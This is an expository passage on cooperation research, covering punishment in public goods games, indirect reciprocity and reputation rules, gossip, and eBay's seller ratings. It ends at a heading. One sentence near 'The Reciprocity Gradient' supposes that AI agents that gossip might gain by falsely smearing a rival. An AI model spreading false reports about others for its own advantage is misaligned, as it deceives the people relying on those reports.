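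Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. A comparison of 16 groups of students cannot separate the effect of courts from everything else that differs between countries such as Denmark and Oman. Cause and effect are also hard to separate within the game, because students in the cities with the most antisocial punishment already contributed less in the first round with fines, before anybody had been fined. Antisocial punishment may drive contributions down, or those students may have expected trouble and contributed less, and the two probably reinforce each other.

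The design also protected punishers, because nobody could take revenge on a particular person. Nikos Nikiforakis removed this protection in a 2008 experiment by adding a stage in which players learned who had fined them and could fine that person back. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all fines. Cooperators became less willing to punish, contributions fell, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. This version is closer to ordinary life, where people usually know who has reported them or told them off.

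Nearly all of these experiments give every player a perfect record of what the others contributed. Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner (2012) tested what happens when the record occasionally shows a player who contributed as not having done so. Over 50 rounds, ordinary fines lowered people's earnings. Fines severe enough to restore cooperation cost so much that players earned about the same as they would have without fines. A group with poor monitoring can therefore do badly with fines even if nobody acts out of spite or revenge.

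### Do fines pay for themselves?

Fines can raise contributions without making anybody richer. A fine destroys both the tokens the punisher spends and those the target loses, so Ana's 5-token fine costs the group 20. The free riding that prompted it cost the group only 12, since four full contributors earn 128 tokens in total, while three full contributors and a free rider earn 116. The group gains from the fine only if it brings at least two rounds of full contributions that would not have happened otherwise.

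In Fehr and Gächter's Zurich data, groups earned about 40% less in the first round with fines than in the first round without them. Fixed groups were better off with fines from the fourth round onwards and earned about 20% more by the tenth. Groups whose members changed every round began to benefit only in the ninth.

Ten rounds may be too short for fines to raise earnings. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) compared groups that played for 10 rounds with groups that played for 50, and told the players in advance which it would be. In the short games, players who could fine each other earned less than players who couldn't. In the long games they earned clearly more, because contributions stayed high and players rarely had to fine anybody once the threat was established. Longer games give players more future cooperation to lose, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and spread the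 cost of the early fines over more rounds.

Anna Dreber and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in the same year. They had 104 people in Boston play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, without knowing how long each pairing would last. Besides cooperating and defecting, players in some sessions could pay 1 unit to make their partner lose 4. This option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned the most tended to punish the least. They usually responded to a defection by defecting, much as in tit-for-tat.

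That result is a correlation, and players who met more defectors had more reason to punish and less chance to earn. It also applies mainly to pairs. A player with one partner can already respond to bad treatment by refusing to cooperate, so a fine adds little beyond its cost. In a group of four, a player who stops contributing in response to a free rider hurts the two innocent members just as much, and they may mistake this for free riding and stop contributing too. *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2016) attributes the failure of reciprocity in groups to this difficulty of coordinating against a free rider. A fine is useful in a group because it can target one person.

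Rewards can also target individuals. Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) let 192 people in fixed groups of four reward or fine each other over many rounds. Rewards kept contributions about as high as fines did and left players with more money, because rewards created wealth while fines destroyed it. This result depended on each reward being worth three times what it cost the giver, which is easier to arrange in a laboratory than elsewhere. Rewards also become more expensive as cooperation spreads, since there are more people to reward, whereas effective fines are needed less often.

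People may come to prefer fines once they have seen how groups do with and without them. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let 84 people choose at the start of each of 30 rounds between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the sanctioning group could spend tokens to fine or reward each other. Only about a third chose that group at first. Its contributions rose towards the maximum while contributions in the other group collapsed, and by the end nearly everyone had joined the sanctioning group. Many people who had free ridden in the group without sanctions began contributing as soon as they switched, and some also began to punish.

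The players could see how much people in both groups were earning, so they did not need foresight to switch. The experiment took place in Germany, and it is unclear whether students in Athens or Muscat would have moved to a group in which high contributors risk a fine. Even in Germany, most players first chose the group without sanctions, which was about to fail, so a vote before the first round would have rejected sanctions.

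### Paying into a fund

A group can also collect the money for punishment in advance. In the 1980s Toshio Yamagishi let players pay into a fund used to fine whoever contributed least to the public good, and found that this raised contributions.

Suppose that the four players in the standard game each pay a fee *f* before every round, and that a fund can take three tokens from an offender for every token it holds. A player who neither contributes nor pays the fee gains 12 + *f*. The other three have paid in 3*f*, enough for a fine of 9*f*. The fine is larger than the gain when

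9*f* > 12 + *f*,

that is, when the fee is more than 1.5 tokens. With a fee of 1.6, everybody earns 30.4 tokens a round if all contribute, compared with 32 under fines between individuals that nobody ever has to impose, and 20 if cooperation fails.

The fund deals with second-order free riders because its fee is due every round. When punishment is left to individuals and everyone contributes, nobody can tell who would punish a free rider and who wouldn't. The fund records who has paid and can fine those who haven't. Karl Sigmund and colleagues modelled this difference in 2010. The players in their model imitated whoever was doing well, and they settled on a fund only if it also fined people who hadn't paid into it. Otherwise, individual punishment won because it costs nothing when everyone contributes. Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski found a similar pattern with real players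 in 2012.

A fund can also prevent some of the damage that individuals do with fines. It can follow one rule about whom to punish, and a fined player has no particular person to take revenge on. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the harm antisocial punishment does is another reason modern societies discourage revenge and leave punishment to the state.

The most obvious cost is the 1.6 tokens, which players pay even when nobody free rides. Whoever runs the fund may also abuse it. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2017) gave one player the power to punish on behalf of the group, then let the others offer that player bribes, and contributions fell.

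Official incentives can also weaken the informal punishment of free riders. Fuster and Meier suggest that people punish free riders partly out of anger, and that an extra payment for contributing makes them less angry because free riders no longer come out so far ahead. In their experiment, players with such an incentive fined free riders less harshly, and contributions were no higher than without it. Threats can similarly reduce goodwill. In a 2003 experiment, Fehr and Rockenbach let investors hand money to a partner, who received three times as much and could return any amount. Partners returned less to investors who threatened a fine than to investors who had no way to impose one. They returned most to investors who could have threatened a fine but did not.

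Herrmann and colleagues found that informal fines worked better in countries with a stronger rule of law, where students wasted fewer of them on cooperators. This suggests that official and informal enforcement support each other. If central punishment replaced good behaviour between individuals, informal fines should have worked best in countries with weak courts, where people need them most.

### Outside the laboratory

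The basic laboratory result has held up well. Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange combined the results of many experiments in 2011 and found that punishment clearly increases cooperation on average, and more so when it costs the punisher something. Balliet and Van Lange found in 2013 that punishment works better in countries where people trust each other more, which fits the results from the 16 cities. But there are exceptions, such as a 2009 study in which Jia-Jia Wu and colleagues repeated Dreber's experiment with students in Beijing and found that the option to punish did not increase cooperation.

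Evidence from everyday life is weaker. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) had actors drop litter or block the escalator in front of other passengers in Athens metro stations. Most of the time nobody said anything. When asked afterwards why they had not intervened, people commonly said they feared the offender's reaction. Athens was also one of the cities where fines failed in the laboratory, so people may intervene more often elsewhere.

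The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that anthropologists have found few clear examples of individuals who punish a free rider alone at great personal sacrifice. In small societies, people gossip about offenders, mock them, avoid them or act against them as a group, none of which demands much of any one person. Communities that share a forest or a fishery often appoint monitors and begin with small fines. Defenders of the experiments can reply that, as with the cleaner fish, rare sightings of punishment are poor evidence against it, and that the experiments were meant to find out whether people have a taste for punishing free riders, which they plainly do. But Guala's objection is a good reason not to treat the laboratory fine as a model of how real groups keep order.

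A much larger experiment has since shown that the benefits of fines depend strongly on the rules of the game. Mohammed Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran 360 versions of the public goods game with about 7,100 people, varying 14 features such as group size, the number of rounds and the price of a fine. Fines consistently increased contributions, but their effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43% to a loss of 44%. The best single predictor of whether a group would benefit was whether its members could talk to each other, which the players in Zurich and in the 16 cities could not do.

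## Helping games in which strangers see each other's record

Fining a free rider costs the punisher money, so people are tempted to leave it to others, whereas refusing a free rider a favour saves money. A group could therefore enforce cooperation cheaply if its members helped people who had helped others and turned away people who hadn't. Treating people according to how they have treated others is called indirect reciprocity. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment couldn't do this because they could not track one another between rounds.

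Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. One player, the donor, can pay a cost *c* to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit *b*. If the donor refuses, neither gets anything. Players change partners each time, so the recipient cannot return the favour. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, a player who gives once and receives once gains 2, but giving by itself always loses 1.

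### How well known must a record be?

Suppose that donors help everybody except people they know to have refused last time, and give the benefit of the doubt to anyone whose record they don't know. A donor who refuses saves *c*. When that player next needs help, the new donor knows about the refusal with probability *q* and turns the player away, at a loss of *b*. Refusing therefore costs *qb* on average, and helping pays only if *qb* > *c*, that is, if

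*q* > *c*/*b*.

If help gives the recipient *b* = 3 and takes *c* = 1 from the donor, selfish players will help only if donors know more than a third of the records. When donors know half of them, a player who refuses saves 1 but loses an average of 1.5 in later help. When they know one in five, the loss is only 0.6, so a selfish player will refuse.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998) derived this condition in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* and noted that it closely resembles Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection favors helping a relative when relatedness exceeds *c*/*b*. Here, knowing someone's record takes the place of being related to them.

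The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Players must also expect enough rounds for a bad record to reduce the help they receive. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, where each player is either a donor or a recipient in every round, the average number of rounds must exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). With the same costs and benefits, that is 2 rounds if donors know every record, 5 if they know half, and 11 if they know 40%. Enough donors must also act on what they know. A bad record makes no difference to a donor who helps everyone or no one, so if only a share *x* of donors check records, a refusal lowers the player's expected benefit by *xqb*. When donors know half the records, more than two thirds of them must check, even in a long game.

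### Image scoring and its flaw

Nowak and Sigmund used a record-keeping rule they called image scoring. Every player starts with a score of 0. A donor's score rises by one for helping and falls by one for refusing, while the recipient's score stays the same. Each player has a fixed threshold and helps only recipients whose score is at least that high.

In one simulation, 100 players began with random thresholds, some so low that they helped everybody and some so high that they helped nobody. In each generation, 125 random pairs played, and players then had offspring in proportion to their earnings. The offspring inherited their parent's threshold but not its score. When the benefit of help was ten times the cost, every player had a threshold of 0 after 166 generations, so all of them helped anyone who had helped at least as often as refused.

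Cooperation rose and fell when Nowak and Sigmund allowed occasional mutations. When everybody is helping, a player who never checks records does just as well as one who does, so unconditional helpers can become more common by chance. Defectors then exploit these helpers and spread until players who check records drive them out again. The unconditional helpers resemble second-order free riders, since they leave it to others to refuse help to defectors.

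Cooperative thresholds (0 or lower) were also less common in larger groups when only about ten random onlookers saw each decision. They made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

A more basic problem with image scoring is that it penalizes justified refusals. For example, Dan has a bad record because he refused to help somebody with a good one. Carla meets Dan and refuses to help him, as she is supposed to, but her score falls. Bob meets Carla next, sees only that she refused somebody, and refuses to help her, so his score falls too.

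Carla would have done better to help Dan. Helping him reduces her payoff by 1, while refusing reduces it by 3*q* because she receives less help later. If *q* is high enough for indirect reciprocity to work, it is also high enough to make Carla help a known defector. A selfish player should therefore ignore other people's records, and once everybody does, defectors receive as much help as anyone else. Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged that players who punish in this way lower their own score. A donor who fails to help by mistake can also set off a chain of refusals. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* lists several later models in which image scoring could not keep cooperation stable once players made such errors.

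### Asking who was refused

The solution is to consider whom Carla refused. The economist Robert Sugden suggested in 1986 that people should lose their good standing only for refusing someone who deserved help. The table compares image scoring with a simple version of Sugden's rule and with a stricter rule called stern judging, under which people also lose their good standing for helping someone undeserving.

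| What Carla does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helps a good player** | good | good | good |
| **Refuses a good player** | bad | bad | bad |
| **Helps a bad player** | good | good | bad |
| **Refuses a bad player** | bad | good | good |

Under either of the newer rules, Carla can turn Dan down and keep her good name, so Bob helps her. She ends up better off than if she had helped Dan. Dan can recover his own good name by helping someone who has one.

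In *The leading eight* (2006), Ohtsuki and Iwasa analysed the best rules from their exhaustive search, published in 2004. A judgement can depend on the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and whether the donor helped. A rule can label each of the eight resulting situations good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways of assigning reputations. A donor's decision can depend on the two reputations, which gives four situations and 2⁴ = 16 ways of deciding whom to help. Of the 4,096 combinations, eight kept cooperation high and stable even though players sometimes made mistakes. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) states more precisely that the eight reach full cooperation as errors become very rare.

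The eight rules assign the same reputation in five of the eight situations. In four of these, the recipient is good, and a player who helps becomes good while one who refuses becomes bad, whatever their reputation was before. In the fifth, a good player who refuses a bad one stays good. Either reputation is allowed in each of the remaining three situations, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Image scoring differs from the five shared assignments only in the fifth situation, where it makes the good player bad.

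A group with rules like these has little need for costly punishment. In 2009, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak compared costly punishment with refusing help and found that punishment made the group better off only in a narrow range of conditions.

### What people do with records

Wedekind and Milinski (2000) tested whether people pay attention to such records in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*. They had 79 people play in groups of about ten. Players were identified by numbers instead of names, and a public display showed everyone's past decisions. Each player could give money six times. Donors gave more often to people who had been generous to others.

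In *Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020), a team at Middlesex University repeated the experiment with 60 people. Donors saw how often the recipient had given in up to five previous turns and could then give 50p, which the experimenters turned into £2 for the recipient. Recipients who got money had scores 0.92 points above their group's average, while those who were turned down scored 0.46 below it. This comparison left out eleven players who had always given or always refused.

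Generosity did not pay in either experiment. In the repeat, a player's final score had no significant relation to the money earned. Conditions should have favoured generosity, since *c*/*b* was only 1/4 and donors could always see the record, but the theory also assumes that donors refuse anyone with a bad record. Many donors instead gave to people with poor records or turned down people with good ones. Refusing to give saves 50p, so generosity pays only if a refusal costs the player at least that much, a quarter of a £2 gift, in later rounds. With such inconsistent donors, it may not. The Middlesex team thought that twelve rounds were too few for generosity to pay off. Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers*, found that generosity to strangers paid only when players could also punish unhelpful strangers.

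Dirk Engelmann and Urs Fischbacher (2009) tested whether people help to reward kindness or to earn a good record. At any time, only half of their players had a public record. Players without one still favoured recipients who had helped others, which suggests that they wanted to reward kindness. But having a public record made players more helpful, and the strategic motive of earning a good record mattered at least as much as the wish to reward kindness.

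The evidence is less clear on whether people judge refusals as the eight rules require. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tested this with 23 groups of seven and found little sign that players excused a justified refusal, though Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels found evidence in 2005 that players did. More recent work by Isamu Okada and colleagues suggests that people use only some of the information they see. Counting good deeds is much easier than judging Carla properly, which requires knowing about Dan and, to judge Dan, about whoever he refused.

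### Using one game to support another

People seem to judge others in one kind of interaction by how they behaved in another. Manfred Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck (2002) put 114 students into 19 groups of six and combined the donation game with a public goods game. Each student kept the same pseudonym throughout. In the donation game, a donor could pay 2.50 German marks to give someone 4 marks. In the public goods game, each student could contribute 2.50 marks, and the experimenters doubled the total and divided it among all six. Donors saw what the recipient had done in both games.

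Ten groups alternated between the public goods game and the donation game for 16 rounds. The other nine played eight rounds of the public goods game and then eight of the donation game. Their contributions to the public good declined in the usual way. In the alternating groups contributions stayed high, and the players earned significantly more from the public goods rounds. Students who had just refused to contribute were more likely to be turned down in the next donation round.

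A contributor got back only 0.83 of the 2.50 marks given, a net cost of 1.67 marks. Contributing was therefore worthwhile if it brought the contributor, on average, at least 0.42 extra gifts of 4 marks. The students who refused to give to a free rider also saved 2.50 marks.

Every group ended with four more public goods rounds. The researchers told ten of the groups that no donation rounds would follow, and contributions in those groups fell. In the other nine groups, contributions held up. The alternating groups all had the same history of cooperation by then, so the difference must have come from what the students expected to happen next.

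In another experiment, the same researchers let students give money to UNICEF in front of their group. Students who gave more received more help from the others and more votes in a student council election. The researchers also placed a pretend player in each group. Those that never gave to UNICEF were refused help 52% of the time, compared with 30% for those that always gave. Even so, each mark given to UNICEF brought back only a third of a mark in help.

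### Gossip and facts

Outside the laboratory, people can't see a record of everyone's past decisions, so they rely on what others tell them. About two thirds of conversation concerns social topics, according to research cited in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*.

In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues, 2007), 14 groups of nine students wrote comments about each other in a donation game. MindBlog's *facts are no match for gossip* (2007) quotes two of the comments, which translate as "generous player!" and "nasty miser". Most comments were accurate, and donors gave more often after reading praise than after reading criticism, so gossip could substitute for a record.

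Comments about a player's behaviour also influenced donors who could see the record for themselves. Donors gave more or less depending on the comment, even when the experimenters had made it up. The comment added no facts, so a careful donor should have ignored it. Perhaps donors took it as a sign of how other people would judge the same record, which might be useful to know. Someone can apparently ruin a player's reputation even when donors can see the true record.

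A follow-up in Sommerfeld's doctoral thesis, *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View* (2008), found that donors who read several comments were harder to mislead than donors who read one, and gave more of their help to cooperative players. Reading several comments will not help much if the people gossiping share a reason to lie. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* states its main finding in its title.

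### One mistake, many disagreements

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. This is nearly true when a commercial rating system publishes a single score for each seller, but most people form their own opinions and sometimes misread what they see.

Suppose that Dan now has a clean record under stern judging, and he helps a good player. Bob sees this correctly, but Eve thinks that Dan refused, so Bob considers him good and Eve considers him bad. Carla, who agrees with Bob, then helps Dan. Bob approves, but Eve believes that Carla has helped a bad player, so she considers Carla bad too. When Frank helps Carla, Eve considers him bad for the same reason. Bob and Eve follow the same rule, but Eve's one mistake has led them to disagree about three people.

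How far does this go? Suppose that two observers see everything and disagree about a share *d* of the population. Let *e* be the probability that exactly one of them misreads a given act. Under stern judging, they will disagree about a donor if they agreed about the recipient and one of them misread the act, or if they disagreed about the recipient and this did not happen. After everyone has acted once as a donor, the share they disagree about is

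*d*′ = (1 − *d*)*e* + *d*(1 − *e*).

This is equivalent to ½ − *d*′ = (1 − 2*e*)(½ − *d*), so the gap between *d* and one half shrinks every round, however small *e* is. If each observer misreads one act in a hundred, *e* is about 2%. Two observers who start in complete agreement will have different opinions of a quarter of the population after 17 rounds, and eventually of about half, as if they had judged everyone by tossing coins. Carla then has no reason to help anybody, because her help is as likely to damage her reputation as to improve it.

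Image scoring avoids this problem because it ignores the recipient's reputation. Two observers who use it disagree only about the 2% of people whose last act one of them misread. Considering the recipient's reputation lets Carla refuse Dan safely, but it also lets disagreement spread.

Christian Hilbe and colleagues (2018) simulated all eight rules with private opinions and occasional misreadings, and found that most were no longer stable. Even when one did take hold, players cooperated much less if errors were common. Satoshi Uchida and Tatsuya Sasaki had already examined the problem for one rule in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (2013).

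### Ways to restore agreement

One remedy is a more forgiving rule. Under simple standing, anyone who helps becomes good, so each act of help brings Bob and Eve into agreement about the helper, whatever they think of the recipient, and only refusals spread disagreement. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) showed mathematically that when opinions are private, cooperation can be stable with simple standing but never with stern judging. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* compares how quickly the eight rules recover from a single disagreement, and finds that the speed depends largely on how they treat a good player who helps a bad one.

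Being generous at random works less well. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tested two versions. Observers who sometimes rated bad players as good mostly added noise, which let defectors into the population. When donors sometimes helped players they considered bad, cooperation improved under a few of the rules but never became complete.

Finer scores are more promising. Laura Schmid and colleagues (2023) let players rate each other on a scale of several steps and help anyone rated above a threshold. One misread act then moves a rating by one step, which usually leaves it on the same side of the threshold, so Eve would keep helping Dan. Under this system, four of the eight rules worked well even when information was private and unreliable.

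Marcus Krellner and The Anh Han suggest that donors use a strategy they call pleasing, which means asking others about the recipient and acting as they would expect. Carla would help Dan if most of the people she asked thought well of him, even if she did not. This protects her reputation, and asking only a few people is enough. But if most people believed a false rumour about someone she knew to be good, she would refuse to help him.

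*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) offers one explanation of when all these remedies should work. In its model, the stability of cooperation depends on how strongly people's opinions are correlated, and no cooperative rule is stable if opinions are statistically independent. Observers do not have to agree about everyone, and *We both think you did wrong* (2023) shows that some rules produce a high level of agreement even when people judge separately. Gossip or a shared record can also align opinions, but people can agree on something false, as Sommerfeld's experiment with students showed.

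*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) calculates which rules stay stable when players sometimes act, see or judge wrongly but still agree on reputations. The paper describes such agreement as "a strong idealization", but a designer who can publish one record for everybody may come close to it.

In two papers from 2026, agents learn their strategies instead of inheriting them. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* has agents learn the donation game by trial and error. They see a partner's reputation with probability *q* and otherwise assume it is good. The paper's main argument is that agents cooperate more when they give more weight to future rewards. This fits the behavior of the students who stopped contributing once they knew no donation rounds would follow.

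In most of the older models, observers honestly report what they saw and lose nothing by doing so. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) treats deciding what to say about others as separate from deciding whom to help. This distinction also matters for AI agents that gossip. Carla might gain by falsely calling Dan a miser, for example if they are competing for the same donor.

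## Seller ratings on eBay

In the donation-game experiments, the experimenters recorded every decision and showed it to everyone. An online marketplace cannot check whether a parcel contained what the seller promised, so it relies on reports from the traders, who may be busy, afraid or dishonest. eBay, an auction site founded in 1995, built the best-known system of this kind, and economists have studied it for more than two decades.

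eBay buyers usually pay first and then wait for the parcel, so they take much the same risk as Rowan's agent did with the bicycle. Tadelis, in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, points out that people on such sites cannot handle the goods and may not be able to check who the other party is, and that many observers did not foresee the growth of these markets.

eBay asked the buyer and seller to rate each other after every sale with +1, 0 or −1 and a one-line comment. A seller's score was the number of different people who had given a positive rating minus the number who had given a negative one, and eBay showed it on each listing. This resembles image scoring, but buyers have an easier job than donors do. A buyer who avoids a badly rated seller is protecting his own money. Only completed sales produce ratings, so avoiding a seller cannot hurt the buyer's own score either.

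Writing a rating takes time and mostly helps other people, so a selfish buyer wouldn't bother. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, report that about half of buyers left one anyway, apparently out of courtesy.

### What buyers paid for a good record

Most early studies found that sellers with better records got higher prices, but those sellers might also have written better descriptions or sold better goods. Resnick and colleagues isolated the effect of reputation with the help of John Swanson, a dealer in vintage postcards who had a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. Swanson made up 200 pairs of similar lots. He offered one lot of each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new identities with no feedback. He gave every buyer the same service and listed the two lots in different weeks so that bidders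 would not notice the pairs.

Swanson sold 63% of the lots under his established name and 56% under the new ones. After allowing for the unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more, or $1.23 at the median price of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% less to 19% more. Part of the premium may have come from bidders' earlier dealings with Swanson. When each bidder is counted once per lot, people who had already rated him made up 24% of bidders under his established name and 11% under the new ones.

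The researchers then bought postcards from three of their own new identities and left one or two complaints about each. In 35 further pairs, the sellers without complaints sold 16 lots and the sellers with complaints sold 14, and the complaints did not lower prices. Buyers had reason to care about complaints, because in eBay data from 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints received a neutral or negative rating for 0.7% of their next sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers with one earlier complaint.

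Resnick and colleagues suspect that most bidders looked only at the overall score, which the complaints hardly changed, and never clicked through to the comments. In support of this, Luis Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

### Turning reports into a score

Subtracting bad reports from good ones hides how many bad reports a seller has. A seller with 100 good reports and 94 bad ones gets the same score as a seller with six good reports and no bad ones. Percentages have a different problem, since a seller with one good report and no bad ones scores 100%.

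Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, used a formula from probability theory instead. Suppose that a seller deals honestly with some unknown probability, and that before any reports come in, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *r* good reports and *s* bad ones, the best estimate of that probability is

(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

The formula amounts to starting everyone with one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. Real reports gradually outweigh these two.

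| Good reports | Bad reports | Good minus bad | Percentage good | Beta estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 100% | 0.88 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 80% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 94 | 6 | 52% | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1,999 | 99.95% | 0.999 |

The newcomer's starting score of 0.5 is an assumption, and it looks too low for eBay. For sellers with 5 to 20 good reports and no bad ones, the formula predicts trouble in about 5 to 14% of sales, but buyers reported it in only 0.7%. A designer who knows that most sellers are honest can start newcomers with more imaginary good reports.

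The formula also counts every report equally, so ten friends who praise each other count for as much as ten real customers. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) addressed this problem in file-sharing networks, where people downloaded files directly from strangers' computers and some files were fakes that spread themselves. EigenTrust gives more weight to reports from users whom others trust.

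Each user subtracts bad downloads from good ones for every other user, counts negative totals as zero, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. If Ana has had six more good files than bad from Bob and two more from Carla, she gives Bob 0.75 of her trust and Carla 0.25. The algorithm then adds up the trust each user receives, weighting each share by the trust of the person who gave it. This changes everyone's weight, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing much. Google's original method of ranking web pages by their links works similarly.

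Weighting alone would not stop a group whose members trust only each other. Any trust that honest users gave the group would stay there, and over many repetitions the group would end up with all of it. EigenTrust therefore returns a fixed share *a* of all trust in each round to a few users whom the designers trust from the start. Suppose that honest users give a share *e* of their trust to the group because it has sent them some good files, and that none of the pre-trusted users belong to it. The group's total trust *M* then settles where

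*M* = (1 − *a*)[*M* + *e*(1 − *M*)],

which gives

*M* = (1 − *a*)*e*/[*a* + (1 − *a*)*e*].

If *a* is 10% and honest users give the group 1% of their trust, the group ends up with about 8% of the total. A group that honest users don't trust at all gets none, no matter how many members it has or how much they praise each other. But a group that earns 10% of honest users' trust would hold 47% of the total, so it can still profit from behaving well for a while. The method also depends on choosing the right people to trust at the start.

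### Sellers who hit back

A better formula for seller ratings helps little if buyers are afraid to report what happened. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) analysed about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers each left feedback about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left feedback in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%.

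Sellers often waited for the buyer to rate first. When both sides gave a bad rating, the seller's came second in more than 85% of cases. When a seller gave a negative rating second, it typically came within a day of a negative rating from the buyer, but about three days after a positive one. A bad rating could hurt the buyer too, since most eBay users both bought and sold, and the feedback score combined ratings from both roles.

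Retaliation made up less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left feedback, but fear of it seems to have kept many more buyers quiet. Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions, but sellers received negative ratings only about 1% of the time. As in Nikiforakis's experiment with fines, people punished others less when they could be identified and punished in return.

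eBay could have stopped sellers from rating buyers, but the exchange of ratings was also useful. Sellers often promised a positive rating in return for one, which got many successful sales onto the record. Bolton and colleagues compared two smaller changes. One kept both ratings hidden until each side had rated or the deadline had passed. The other kept the open ratings but let buyers add a more detailed one that the seller could not answer.

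An experiment with 192 students in Cologne tested both changes, the additional rating and hidden ratings. In each of 60 rounds, three students bid for an item, and the seller chose how much of its quality to deliver after the auction had fixed the price. Under the old rules, trade achieved 47% of the possible gains. That share was 27% higher with the additional rating and 16% higher with hidden ratings, though the second difference could have been due to chance. Buyers also left feedback less often when ratings were hidden. Both changes made a good score more informative. A seller with a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering at least 90% of full quality under the old rules, and about an 80% chance under either new system.

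eBay introduced the additional rating in spring 2007. Buyers could now give one to five points for the accuracy of the description, communication, delivery time and postage charges. eBay published only averages, so that sellers could not tell who had given which rating. Some buyers used it to complain in secret. Of those who gave the lowest detailed ratings, about 15% still gave the seller a positive rating in public. Sellers answered only 0.4% of these secret complaints with a negative rating, compared with 47% when the buyer had also complained openly.

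In 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings at all. Saeedi reports that the marketplace's overall quality improved after eBay acted against retaliation. Unlike the laboratory result, this improvement could be due to other changes at eBay around the same time.

### Silent buyers and rising scores

Fear of retaliation is only one reason unhappy buyers leave no feedback. Chicago Booth's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles* notes that complaining takes more effort than doing nothing, and that at least one seller sued a buyer over negative feedback. The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis used missing feedback as evidence by dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, while eBay divided them by only the transactions that had received feedback.

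Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales. The first has 80 positive ratings and one negative, and the second has 50 positive and none negative. On eBay's measure, the share of ratings that are positive, the second seller looks better, with 100% against 98.8%. On Nosko and Tadelis's measure, the share of all sales that earned a positive rating, the first is far ahead, with 80% against 50%. Some buyers leave no rating merely because they are busy, but both sellers should have about the same share of busy customers, so a large gap probably means that more of the second seller's customers were unhappy. Nosko and Tadelis tested their measure in a large experiment on eBay and concluded that the site could benefit from promoting sellers who did well on it. But if eBay displayed this figure, sellers would have a reason to pester every customer for praise, and buyers would learn less from silence.

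Buyers who do leave ratings have also become more generous. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that average seller ratings rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Better service could explain some of the increase, but an earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35 to 45% of it in one marketplace with detailed records to lower standards among raters.

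Ratings rise because a rating hurts a seller only if it is lower than other people expect. When many sellers average four stars, a four-star rating does no harm, but some buyers feel bad about giving it or fear an argument, so they give five. The average rises, four stars begins to look like a complaint, and more buyers switch to five. The marketplace in the earlier version had also introduced a new kind of feedback that people gave candidly while it was private, and scores began to climb once it became public. When most sellers are close to the maximum and, as Filippas says in INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?*, "everything looks nearly perfect", buyers can no longer tell an excellent seller from an adequate one.

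High ratings can still be informative if good and bad sellers receive them at different rates. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) accounts for unhappy buyers being less likely to leave a rating, and estimates that eBay ratings identify a seller's type with more than 95% likelihood after 25 transactions. A shop can make 25 sales in a day, but someone clearing out a garage may never make that many. eBay's ratings are still useful despite inflation, though a buyer who only compares a 99% score with a 100% score may miss most of the information in them.

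### Bought praise

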